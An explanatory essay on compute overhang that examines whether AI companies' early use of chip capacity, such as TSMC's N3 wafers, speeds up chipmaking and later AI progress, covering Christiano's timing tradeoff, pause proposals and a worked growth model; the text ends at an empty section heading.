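# Compute overhang: does using available hardware sooner speed up chipmaking and later AI progress?

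## What a compute overhang is and how it could affect chipmaking

A compute overhang is computing hardware, or factory capacity for making it, that AI could quickly use but does not yet. "Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The phrase comes from forecasting, where it helps explain how AI might advance suddenly. If hardware is sitting idle, a developer can use more compute at once instead of waiting for someone to build more hardware.

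Since 2022 AI companies have taken over much of the chip capacity that used to serve other products. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, manufacturers made nearly 100 million graphics processors (GPUs) a year, most of them for video games. The calculations behind game graphics resemble those behind language models, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how easily chipmakers could switch both the chips and the factories to AI. AI companies then took capacity from phone chips at TSMC, a Taiwanese company that is the largest foundry, meaning a manufacturer of chips that other firms design. TSMC began selling chips from its 3-nanometre process, N3, in 2023, mainly to makers of phones and PCs such as Apple and Qualcomm. In 2026 all the main families of AI chip moved to N3. Chiam, Xie and Wang's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026)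 puts AI's share of N3 output at just under 60% for 2026 and forecasts 86% for 2027, which would push out nearly all the phone and PC chips.

AI companies may only be getting early what they would have got later anyway, in which case their growth will slow once they have bought all the chipmaking capacity used for phones. Or their spending may also lead TSMC and its suppliers to build factories and develop chips that would otherwise have come later or never, in which case part of the early gain lasts. To compare the two possibilities, we can imagine a second world in which AI companies did not buy the phone makers' capacity until 2028. If the factories and chips of 2032 are the same in both worlds, the gain from buying early was only temporary.

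### What people mean by "overhang"

The word has no settled definition, and people who disagree about overhangs are sometimes talking about different quantities.

In one use of the term, a compute overhang means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it this way, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) describe much the same situation in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. They imagine that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. When somebody finds them, cheap hardware is so plentiful that AIs can copy themselves across it until they outnumber people. If the software instead arrives while hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

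*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), based on a talk given with Carl Shulman, argues that if hardware is the limiting factor, the first human-level AI will run close to the limit of what its makers can afford, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the limiting factor, hardware will improve far beyond what is needed in the meantime, and the eventual jump will be sharp. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant doubted that such a gap would last, because an AI project should already have been using lots of hardware if it was cheap and helpful. This doubt looks reasonable given that developers in 2026 buy nearly every chip they can get, but it doesn't account for sudden gains in efficiency. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines the term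 by those gains, which come from new algorithms that use existing computing power far better than the old ones did.

Zach Stein-Perlman uses "overhang" in a different sense in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. There, it means the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by scaling up training. It is naturally measured in orders of magnitude of training compute, so a lab that could immediately move to a training run 100 times larger has an overhang of two. Stein-Perlman was considering government limits on training and what might happen if a cap were suddenly lifted.

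The Second Thoughts essay uses "compute overhang" in another sense, for chipmaking lines that do not yet serve AI and instead make phone processors, game chips and ordinary memory. The term mainly has that sense here, because the question of whether early use speeds up chipmaking is about these factories. Writers on factories also use the word in slightly different ways. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes a "fab CapEx overhang", where a fab is a chip factory and CapEx is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets. Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have covered three years of TSMC's entire capital spending. This overhang is money that could pay for new factories, and its size is a poor guide to how much existing capacity remains for AI to take over.

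The answer depends on which meaning of overhang is used. Suppose AI companies buy up the remaining phone wafers (a wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once) and fill data centres with the processors. Unused chipmaking capacity falls, but the amount of hardware a future AI could run on rises, because the world now has more AI chips. The effect on training depends on who owns those chips and how they use them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest served cloud customers and tasks such as recommending videos or products. A lab could therefore enlarge its biggest training run by renting chips, or by shifting its own chips from other work, even when no factory had spare capacity. When the run ends, the same machines are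 free to run many copies of the finished model, as *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* points out. AI companies can therefore use up the overhang in the factories while the overhang in the data centres grows, and anyone arguing that heavy chip buying makes a sudden jump less likely has to account for both.

### How an AI chip gets made

A firm such as Nvidia, Google or Amazon designs the processor and sends the design to a foundry, usually TSMC. In a fab, the foundry builds up the circuits on a wafer layer by layer, using lithography machines that print each layer's pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Each generation of this manufacturing technology is called a process node, such as N3 or its successor, N2.

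A processor also needs data at great speed. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory chips that sits right beside the processor. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* notes that Groq and Cerebras have designs that use no HBM and instead build a different kind of memory directly onto the chip. For other designs, the next step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one working unit. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. The finished units go into servers, and the servers go into data centres with power and cooling.

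A shortage at one stage holds back the rest. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the supply of N3 wafers, because packaging lines are useless without wafers to package. The scarcest stage also changes over time. Packaging and electricity for data centres had each held the industry back earlier in the boom, but by January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was telling investors that the problem was chips, not power, as Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports. Companies at the scarcest stage can charge the most, which is how a Stanford course page explains Nvidia's profit margins. High profits at one stage are therefore a rough guide to where extra capacity would help most, but not to whether anyone can add it.

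### Diversion, expansion and better chips

AI can get more computing power from the chip industry in three ways, and a small formula keeps them apart. Let K be the number of advanced wafers that factories produce in a year, s the share of them that goes to AI, and e the computing power that each AI wafer yields once its chips are in service. The computing power that the industry adds for AI in that year is then

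C = K × s × e.

Diversion raises s, by moving existing capacity away from other products. Expansion raises K, through new capacity. Better chips raise e.

Only s has a fixed ceiling of the three, because a share cannot go above 100%. On the N3 node, raising AI's share from just under 60% to 86% increases its output by a little over 40%, even if TSMC adds no wafers. Going from 86% to 100% adds only about 16% more, and then there are no N3 wafers left to divert. The absolute numbers are modest too. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers would take 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and that moving a quarter of them to AI would allow about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors. At that rate, the entire phone allocation would make under three million.

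Memory is harder to divert to AI than processors are. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and the ratio is approaching four with the newest generation, so each extra bit for AI leaves several fewer for phones and laptops. By the same authors' figures, a 10% fall in consumer device shipments would free only about 3% of total memory demand. Second Thoughts reports an analyst's forecast that AI would take most of the world's memory output in 2026 and 69% in 2027, and concludes that little capacity is left to shift.

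These moves are only partly a loss for the other products, because some phone makers had already planned to leave N3 for N2, and the squeeze speeds up that move. If N2 gets paying customers sooner as a result, the diversion of N3 capacity gives TSMC a reason to expand N2. This is an inference that the shares alone cannot confirm.

TSMC is also expanding N3 capacity. It does not normally add capacity to a node once the node has reached its planned level. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand; Arizona 2nd Fab 3nm Volume Production* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Wei said the company was doing so anyway because of AI demand, and that its plans included a new 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan. Expansion can be hard to distinguish from diversion. Wccftech's *TSMC reportedly converting its 4nm node capacity into 3nm chip production lines* relays a Taiwanese press report that TSMC was turning older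 phone-chip lines into N3 lines and reusing most of the equipment. This adds N3 capacity, but across TSMC as a whole it is largely diversion, with some upgrading of machines.

Chips can improve through a finer process node, a better design or faster memory. Nvidia's move from its Blackwell processors to Rubin, for instance, brings both a newer node and 50% more HBM per processor. A better design increases the computing power from every later wafer, whereas AI companies can divert a given wafer from phones only once. Early AI demand would have its most lasting effect through such improvements, if it paid for research that would otherwise have happened later or not at all.

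### From more use to faster progress

Early use has a lasting effect only if each step in a causal chain occurs. Heavier use of AI brings in revenue and makes its abilities visible. AI companies then order more chips, and suppliers come to expect more orders in the future. Suppliers therefore invest in capacity and research. This investment leads to more and better chips, which make AI progress faster than it would otherwise have been.

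There is good evidence that use brings revenue. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic added $6 billion to its annualised revenue in February 2026, mostly because of its coding tool, and would have added more with more compute. Stein-Perlman lists revenue among several feedback loops in AI development and adds that the promise of better systems also attracts investment before any revenue arrives. However, *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the current growth in training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

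Revenue matters for the next step because nobody knows in advance how well a very large investment will pay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects investors to spend in stages, deploying a product and checking the returns before deciding whether to spend ten times as much. If they do, deploying AI sooner gives them this evidence sooner, and the next round of orders can start earlier. Something like this seems to have happened in the spring of 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that several labs were worried they had bought too little compute, only months after commentators warned of a bubble.

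Chipmakers have responded more slowly. The AI buildout began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital expenditure did not pass its previous peak until 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had raised N3 output to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month and still could not meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026). There is better evidence for the final step, from chips to AI progress. Compute correlates strongly with what models can do, and Epoch AI adds that researchers with less compute run fewer or smaller experiments and so find fewer new algorithms.

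The chain can fail in two places. The first is a bottleneck that extra resources cannot relieve, in which case higher demand raises prices and profits without producing many more chips. The price increases of up to 15% that TechNode expected for TSMC's N3 process could be an early sign of this. They could also occur while new capacity is on its way, because TSMC has to build factory space before it can install machines. A shortage of skilled labour may be harder to relieve. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that such a shortage makes it unlikely that growth in manufacturing capacity alone will bring the cumulative total above 10^36 calculations by 2034. They still think a large expansion over current production is plausible, so the shortage would limit the size of the response but not necessarily prevent it.

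The other break is harder to observe. Suppliers build for the orders they expect, whether or not current use reflects them. If TSMC would have foreseen the demand of 2030 anyway, the phone wafers that AI companies bought in 2026 did not change its plans. The events of 2026 count against the strong version of this argument, since TSMC and several AI labs had plainly underestimated demand and revised their plans when it arrived. But TSMC also relies on multi-year commitments from AI labs, which can back their forecasts with money before the use exists. To credit a new fab to early use, one would have to show that TSMC would have built it later, or not at all, based on such forecasts alone.

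## The argument over using hardware now or later

Faster AI progress now may lead to slower progress later. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought it plausible that making AI look a year better today would bring forward the arrival of very powerful AI by only about half a year. Progress also depends on investors raising their spending, chips improving, new researchers being trained, and companies turning models into products, all of which take time however good today's systems are. Impressive AI speeds up these processes by attracting money and people, but Christiano argued that a year of visible progress must speed them up by less than a year.

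Suppose AI would otherwise reach a useful level in 2027 and a dangerous one in 2037. If developers rush and reach the useful level in 2026, they would reach the dangerous level in mid-2036, by Christiano's estimate. The world would have one year less before the useful level, but the period between the two levels would grow from ten years to ten and a half. Christiano thought the later time was worth more, because safety researchers would have more relevant systems to study and people take a risk more seriously as it gets closer. If later years are worth exactly twice as much as present ones, the half year gained offsets the year lost.

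The same calculation works for other estimates of the share of an early gain that lasts. If that share is f, a one-year push now brings the dangerous level forward by f years. The push shortens the present period by one year and lengthens the later period by 1 − f years, so it breaks even when a later year is worth 1 / (1 − f) present years. With Christiano's f of 0.5, a later year must be worth two present years, and with an f of 0.8, it must be worth five. If f is 1, the push adds no time later. If f is above 1, which is possible if early success attracts enough extra investment, the push shortens the later period too. The more that early AI demand leads suppliers to build factories and develop better chips, the higher f will be.

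Christiano had already allowed for some of this demand response, since he lists chip progress among the processes that better AI speeds up. But he did not derive his estimate of half from data on chip suppliers, and he was more confident that some slowing would follow than about its size. He expected the size to vary with the kind of progress. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, needs no factory. If researchers miss it this year, somebody will probably find it soon after, so missing it delays progress little in the long run. Chip factories are at the other extreme. A commenter in a related discussion pointed out that the industry cannot make up a five-year delay to a large factory the way programmers can make up lost time in software. Christiano's reasoning therefore implies a higher f for factories than for prompting tricks, and half may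 be too low for hardware.

Some people thought f could be close to 1 for AI as a whole. If capabilities grow exponentially at a fixed rate, jumping a year ahead on the curve makes every later milestone arrive a year early. One researcher who replied to Christiano described a preliminary, unpublished look at past advances in AI and other technologies, which showed no sign that progress slowed in percentage terms after a large advance. This evidence is weak because the dataset was small and most of its trends were roughly exponential anyway.

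Christiano guessed that faster progress had done more good than harm until about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, but had been harmful overall since then. He thought the later slowdown made this harm smaller than it looked, but he did not conclude that AI companies should hurry.

### OpenAI's case for moving early

OpenAI used the argument to support moving quickly. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many people at the company thought the safest path was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI generally smarter than humans, to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. He thought an early arrival would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would probably bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", but he did not estimate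 how much slower. But OpenAI also expected that the most advanced projects might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models.

Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to fill in the argument's missing steps. Neither worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the argument. They agreed that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but in the case they reconstructed, a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer the wait, partly because the compute overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later. A breakthrough in computing technology, a sudden rise in funding, or the end of a government ban on large training runs could make far more compute available at once. Time during takeoff is also more useful than time before it, since researchers can test safety methods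 on very powerful systems and governments tend to regulate in response to events. A leading lab might therefore do well to use up all the overhang, even though AGI would then come sooner.

They say the strategy makes most sense if using up the overhang "will only moderately speed up timelines", or if developers can make takeoff much longer. The first condition requires f to be well below 1. Hadshar and Lintz do not estimate f, and they list whether the overhang will grow or shrink over time as one of the main points of disagreement. They also concede that the overhang may not be unusually low now if the race between developers intensifies.

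One commenter on their post objected that takeoff speed is mostly a property of the technology, so a company can choose to speed AI up but cannot simply choose a slow takeoff. Another calculated the effect of a pause, assuming that better algorithms and cheaper hardware contribute equally to progress and that hardware keeps improving while AI research stops. After a six-month pause, the improved hardware would allow three months' worth of progress when research resumed, so the world would gain six months now and lose three later. This is Christiano's two-to-one exchange in reverse. The calculation holds only if hardware improves at the same rate whether or not AI companies are buying it.

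### What a pause would do to chip supply

If chipmakers carry on as before during a pause in large training runs, hardware accumulates and AI companies can advance suddenly when the pause ends. In August 2023, RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, expected this buildup to be much smaller. If governments stopped large training runs, AI labs would want fewer chips, so the chip industry would spend less on research, build less factory capacity and make fewer chips. Investment in AI research and its infrastructure would fall too, and fewer people would join the field. Many of these steps have to happen in order, so labs could not make up for all of them at once after the pause. RobertM thought a sudden jump would be more plausible if a pause held back only one of these inputs while the rest kept growing.

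RobertM also asked how fast labs could use up any overhang that accumulated. If takeoff would have lasted two years without a pause, the overhang would deprive safety researchers of much of their time with powerful systems only if labs could use it up within months, or a year at most. RobertM doubted they could do it that fast.

If Nvidia and TSMC would cut research and construction when AI companies order less, they should do more of both when AI companies order more, and part of the early gain should last. The cut and the increase may not be the same size, though, because existing factories keep running when orders fall and companies usually finish projects they have already paid for. One commenter thought that because of such commitments, a pause would take a few years to reduce hardware research at all. A one-year pause might then change chip supply very little, while several years of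 rising orders could change it a lot.

Stein-Perlman's post for AI Impacts describes two extreme models of what happens when a lab stops doing bigger training runs and later resumes. In one, the lab immediately catches up to where it would have been (f = 0). In the other, it continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so a one-year pause sets it back by a full year (f = 1). Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but argues that AI progress speeds up further progress in ways that make a full catch-up less realistic.

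There are several of these feedback loops besides revenue and investment. AI tools help researchers work faster. Labs with leading systems find it easier to hire and keep talented people, and exciting results draw more researchers into the same line of work. Chatbots provide data on how people use them, and sufficiently capable systems may produce useful training data themselves. Labs also learn from practice, so a training run of 10^28 calculations would go better for a lab that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. One loop slows progress, because frightening abilities could lead governments or companies to hold back. Stein-Perlman expects the loops to speed up progress overall.

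Revenue and investment can increase chip production because they pay for chip orders, but talent, data and experience would raise f even if chip supply never responded to demand. So if an early gain in AI lasts, that alone will not show that chip suppliers made it last.

### Who else pays for better chips

RobertM's critics replied that AI labs are not the chip industry's only customers. Gamers had paid for much of the early development of the hardware that AI researchers later adopted. People could also still use existing models during a pause on large training runs, and demand for them would probably keep rising. More generally, compute may keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI, according to a comment published by AI Impacts.

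Other uses can help AI in the long run while competing with it for chips. In the discussion of *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, one commenter imagined cryptocurrency miners taking up a growing share of the world's computing power. AI researchers would have less hardware, but the miners' spending might also bring faster GPUs sooner.

The argument that demand from games would keep chips improving without AI is weaker now than it was in 2023, because AI accounts for much more of the demand for chips. Phone makers would take back some of TSMC's capacity if AI orders collapsed, but they would pay for little of the expansion that TSMC has begun because of AI.

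Ordinary AI use is a stronger answer, because some recent proposals for slowing AI deliberately leave it unrestricted. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, subject to independent audits, and then shift it from research on more capable models to serving customers and safety work. In its illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. The company keeps the same number of chips and has more computing power to sell. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) likewise describes capping the compute that labs use for research while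 they continue to deploy AI.

Under plans like these, demand for chips need not fall, so the mechanism RobertM described would have little effect. Labs could also move the chips back to research once the cap ended. The plans could therefore slow AI research for a time and still leave a large overhang in the data centres.

The critics also doubted that demand is what limits the chip industry. RobertM took the GPU shortage of 2023 as evidence that chipmakers build cautiously even in a boom and might build still less in a pause. One commenter suggested that the shortage might instead reflect physical limits on how fast anyone can build, and that Nvidia, a near-monopolist, might be selling fewer chips to charge more. Another thought that scarce expertise and a limited supply chain mattered more than demand. If they are right, neither a pause nor heavy use would change the pace of hardware progress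 much.

A chip shortage is compatible with all of these explanations, so the one in 2026 doesn't settle the matter. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, which supports the physical explanation in the short run. It also reports that demand has outpaced many manufacturers' forecasts. If they had expected more demand, they would presumably have started building earlier, so demand could still matter a great deal over a longer period. Simulations of a halt to compute growth have to assume how much demand matters. Stein-Perlman doubted that history offers a close parallel, though contributors to *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* have proposed some, including American shipbuilding in the Second World War.

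### How large a jump a pause could cause

One of RobertM's critics estimated the jump after a three-year pause. According to the critic, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was four times better at running AI models than the 3090. If Nvidia released three more generations during the pause, each four times better than the last, a dollar would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute at the end. The critic then assumed that algorithms would improve at least as much as hardware, which raises the figure to 4,096, and that companies' willingness to spend on a single training run would double every year, which multiplies it by another eight. The result is a jump of about 32,000 times.

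The figure of 64 is much too high. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020 and the 4090 in 2022. At about two years per generation, a three-year pause covers one and a half generations rather than three, so the gain would be 4^1.5, or 8. Even that assumes each new card costs no more than the one before. Price trends suggest a smaller gain. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) says that the price of a given amount of chip computing power falls by 30% a year. After three years, the price would be 0.7^3, or about 34%, of its starting level, so a dollar would buy about 2.9 times as much computing power.

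The table repeats the critic's calculation with each of these figures. It keeps the assumption that algorithms improve exactly as much as hardware.

| | Critic's figures | One generation every two years | Prices falling 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 64 | 8 | 2.9 |
| Better algorithms | 64 | 8 | 2.9 |
| Higher spending | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total jump | 32,768 | 512 | 68 |

A 68-fold jump would still be large, and it could be larger, because algorithms have historically improved faster than hardware. But higher spending contributes almost as much to the last column as hardware and algorithms together, and it is the least certain of the three. RobertM asked why labs would keep raising their budgets steadily throughout a pause. A lab that spends eight times as much can also get eight times as many chips only if those chips have been made, so the jump depends on what chipmakers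 do during the pause.

The 30% figure comes from a period of heavy AI demand, and a pause could raise or lower it. Chips would improve more slowly if Nvidia and TSMC cut their research. But chips could also become cheaper right away, because Nvidia would find it harder to charge high prices if fewer companies were competing to buy them.

### Altman's chip plan

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* (2024), pointed out that less than a year earlier Altman had said an early AGI would be safer because the compute overhang would be smaller. A huge increase in chip production would make the overhang larger. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise the full sum, but calculated that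 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's global spending on chipmaking equipment. A critic quoted in a forum discussion of Lovely's essay said that nobody could both expand hardware investment by orders of magnitude and cite the danger of an overhang as a reason to push forward.

The overhang argument supports diverting existing capacity to AI early. It supports adding capacity, which Altman's plan would have done, only if AI companies use the new chips as soon as the factories make them.

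Some of Altman's defenders expected that. They thought the danger came from a large stock of idle chips that somebody suddenly puts to use. If every new chip goes straight into an AI data centre, they argued, developers see the effects of each increase in computing power and have a chance to respond. One defender, who worked on AI hardware, added that specialised chips suit particular kinds of model and might not run a very different and more dangerous one. Another thought that any part of the plan that came true would probably have happened anyway.

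An opponent in the same discussion asked them to compare two worlds that differed only in whether Altman pursued the chip plan, and argued that more chips should mean a faster takeoff regardless of how quickly companies used them. The owners of new factories would make whatever sold best, which could include chips flexible enough for any kind of AI. Companies that supply the factories would also gain customers, economies of scale and money for research, and could then lower costs for every chipmaker. RobertM expected a pause to weaken this same demand response, but here one of the heaviest users of compute would be deliberately paying for it.

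The opponent also offered two thought experiments. If a century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, takeoff would be over in a day, so speeding things up does not always make takeoff slower. Delay does not always make it faster either, because if everyone on Earth slept for 20 years and then carried on, takeoff would be no faster than before. Anyone who wants a slow takeoff has to identify the bottleneck that will hold AI back and speed up everything else. Altman's 2023 argument implies that the bottleneck is compute, in which case asking for more chips would work against a slow takeoff.

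Lovely later wrote that the essay had aged well, because OpenAI secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls the overhang argument an excuse and says that Altman's rush to build hardware showed it to be hollow. That rush is better evidence about Altman's sincerity than about whether the argument is right. Using existing hardware early could still slow later progress if nobody built more. But OpenAI, a leading user of compute, also sought far more of it, so it would be unwise to assume that companies will use up an overhang without seeking more hardware.

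Yudkowsky and Soares's other objections would apply even if OpenAI had ordered no chips. Small improvements in intelligence may add up to sudden changes in what an AI can do, as they did when human ancestors became able to build civilisations. An AI that needed much of the world's compute might be clever enough to invent far more efficient algorithms and chips, and thousands of fast AIs could soon follow. There is a lot of room to improve efficiency, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a human body runs on about 100 watts. This kind of overhang comes from making each chip do more, so using every available chip today would not remove it.

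They also reject the idea that building powerful AIs as early as possible will teach developers how to make them safe. If they are right, later years may not be worth twice as much as present ones, in which case Christiano's calculation would weigh against early use even if f is only 0.5.

### Restricting chips as well as training

OpenAI's public position has changed since 2023. In September 2026 its chief scientist said that no lab should keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Some people who want to slow AI down still worry about overhangs. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists them as one way restraint could backfire, though he is more concerned that restraint could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments.

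The most detailed dispute of 2026 is about Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China. From about 2030, the two countries would largely pause progress in AI software while continuing to build compute. A passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026) would allow production to grow fourfold each year. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) compares the accumulating chips to fuel for a fire. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 5^2 = 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be 5^4 = 625 times faster and would take less than a day.

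RobertM's reply doesn't apply to Plan A, because chip orders continue throughout that plan's pause. Forethought leans towards the reverse, with governments banning the construction of new compute and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Countries can add compute later if they need it, but they will be very reluctant to destroy data centres and factories they have already built.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by one of the plan's authors, accepts that if the deal failed, the extra chips could leave the world worse off than if there had been no slowdown. It also cites a co-author's estimate that such a deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. It defends building the chips because governments can guard hardware more easily than algorithms, and because plentiful compute lets developers choose safer but less efficient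 methods. To limit the danger, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the other side could easily attack them. *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is the main source of risk. It argues that researchers would learn more about making AI safe during the pause, and that this might matter more than the speed of the explosion that followed.

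Other proposals would restrict chip production directly:

- Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, calls for a halt to making and selling new AI chips for training clusters, enforced through controls on EUV machines and agreements with manufacturers.
- *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) goes further and would get rid of existing AI chips and the factories that make them. It warns that this becomes less effective with time, as more chips enter use and the technology spreads.
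- *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists milder options too, such as inspecting fabs to make sure that they produce no more than an agreed number of chips or only authorised designs.

If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that stopping production would be simple because there are so few suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on limits to the scale of training, which governments would verify by tracking AI chips and their use.

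Under a production ban, suppliers could not make new AI chips, however much AI companies wanted to spend. Algorithms could still improve and make existing chips more useful, and Knaan Harpaz accepts that this could defeat a moratorium if dangerous training became possible on ordinary hardware. The proposed solution to the overhang is to lift the ban in small steps.

Stein-Perlman lists several ways a cap on training could end suddenly, such as a court ruling against it or a government abandoning it for fear of a rival. Labs could then use the chips that suppliers had kept making during the cap. If a ban on chip production ended suddenly, labs would have better algorithms but no stockpile of new chips, and would have to wait for suppliers to restart or rebuild their factories.

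## Models of the timing, with a worked example

How much of an early gain lasts depends on how chipmakers respond, which a small model can illustrate with numbers. The model uses the formula from above, C = K × s × e, where K is chip capacity, s is AI's share of it, and e is performance per unit. The figures are illustrative round numbers, not forecasts.

Suppose AI starts with 10% of the world's chip capacity. Its share then either grows by 50% a year (the slow path) or triples every year (the fast path) until it reaches 100%. On both paths, chip capacity grows by 10% a year and chip performance by 40%. Since 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54, AI compute would grow by 54% a year even if AI's share never changed.

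### If chipmakers do not respond

While AI's share of computing capacity is rising, AI compute grows 4.6-fold a year on the fast path and 2.3-fold on the slow one. The fast path reaches ten times the starting level after 1.5 years and the slow path after 2.75, a lead of 1.25 years. The lead grows to a maximum of about 1.7 years, when the fast path reaches 25 times the starting level. By then, AI companies on the fast path have taken over all the capacity that used to serve phones, games and everything else, and their compute can grow by only 54% a year. Companies on the slow path still have capacity to divert, so the gap narrows. At 100 times the starting level, the lead is down to two months. Both paths reach 1,000 times the starting level after 10.7 years, so the early lead disappears, as the overhang argument predicts.

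### If chipmakers respond

Now suppose that two years after AI's share passes one half, chipmakers raise capacity growth from 10% to 30% a year and keep it there. The share passes one half after 1.5 years on the fast path and 4 years on the slow one, so chipmakers speed up after 3.5 and 6 years. The table shows how many years each path takes to reach a given level of AI compute.

| AI compute (start = 1) | Fast, no response | Slow, no response | Lead | Fast, with response | Slow, with response | Lead |
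|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 5.33 | 5.50 | 0.17 | 4.81 | 5.50 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 10.67 | 10.67 | 0 | 8.66 | 9.36 | 0.70 |

The chipmakers' response doesn't change the first row, because AI compute has grown tenfold on both paths before chipmakers speed up on either. After that, the lead shrinks as before, but it never falls below about 0.7 years, however much AI compute grows.

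Logarithmic growth rates show why, since they add where ordinary growth factors multiply. Growth of 54% a year is a logarithmic rate of ln 1.54 = 0.43. Once capacity grows by 30%, AI compute grows by a factor of 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82 a year, a rate of 0.60. Call these rates g0 and g1, and let T be how much earlier chipmakers speed up on the fast path, here 2.5 years. AI's rising share multiplies compute by ten on both paths in the end, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is that the fast path has had T more years of growth at g1 instead of g0. This puts it ahead by (g1 − g0) × T = 0.42 on the logarithmic scale, or about 52% more AI compute. The slow path, now growing at g1 itself, needs (g1 − g0) × T / g1 years to cover that distance. So

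lasting lead = T × (1 − g0/g1),

which comes to 2.5 × (1 − 0.43/0.60), or 0.7 years.

The lasting lead cannot be longer than T, however strongly chipmakers respond. If they raised capacity growth to 20% instead of 30%, the lead would settle at about five months, and at 50% just over a year. Extra growth from more factories has the same effect as extra growth from better chips, because only the total growth rate enters the formula. The lasting lead in this example is 56% of the 1.25-year lead at ten times the starting level. That is close to Christiano's estimate of half, but only because of the round numbers used in the example. The lasting lead is 40% of the peak lead of 1.7 years.

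The two-year delay before chipmakers speed up does not appear in the formula either, because it is the same on both paths. A longer delay postpones the lasting lead but does not shrink it. With a five-year delay, the fast path would lose its whole lead around the end of the sixth year and then build a new one of 0.7 years. Somebody who looked at the industry in the sixth year would wrongly conclude that early use had achieved nothing.

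The lasting lead is zero if a bottleneck keeps g1 at g0. It is also zero if chipmakers anticipate demand and build for it on the same dates on both paths, because T is then zero. If chipmakers on the slow path anticipated demand only enough to speed up a year sooner, T would fall to 1.5 years and the lasting lead to five months.

### One-off additions and busts

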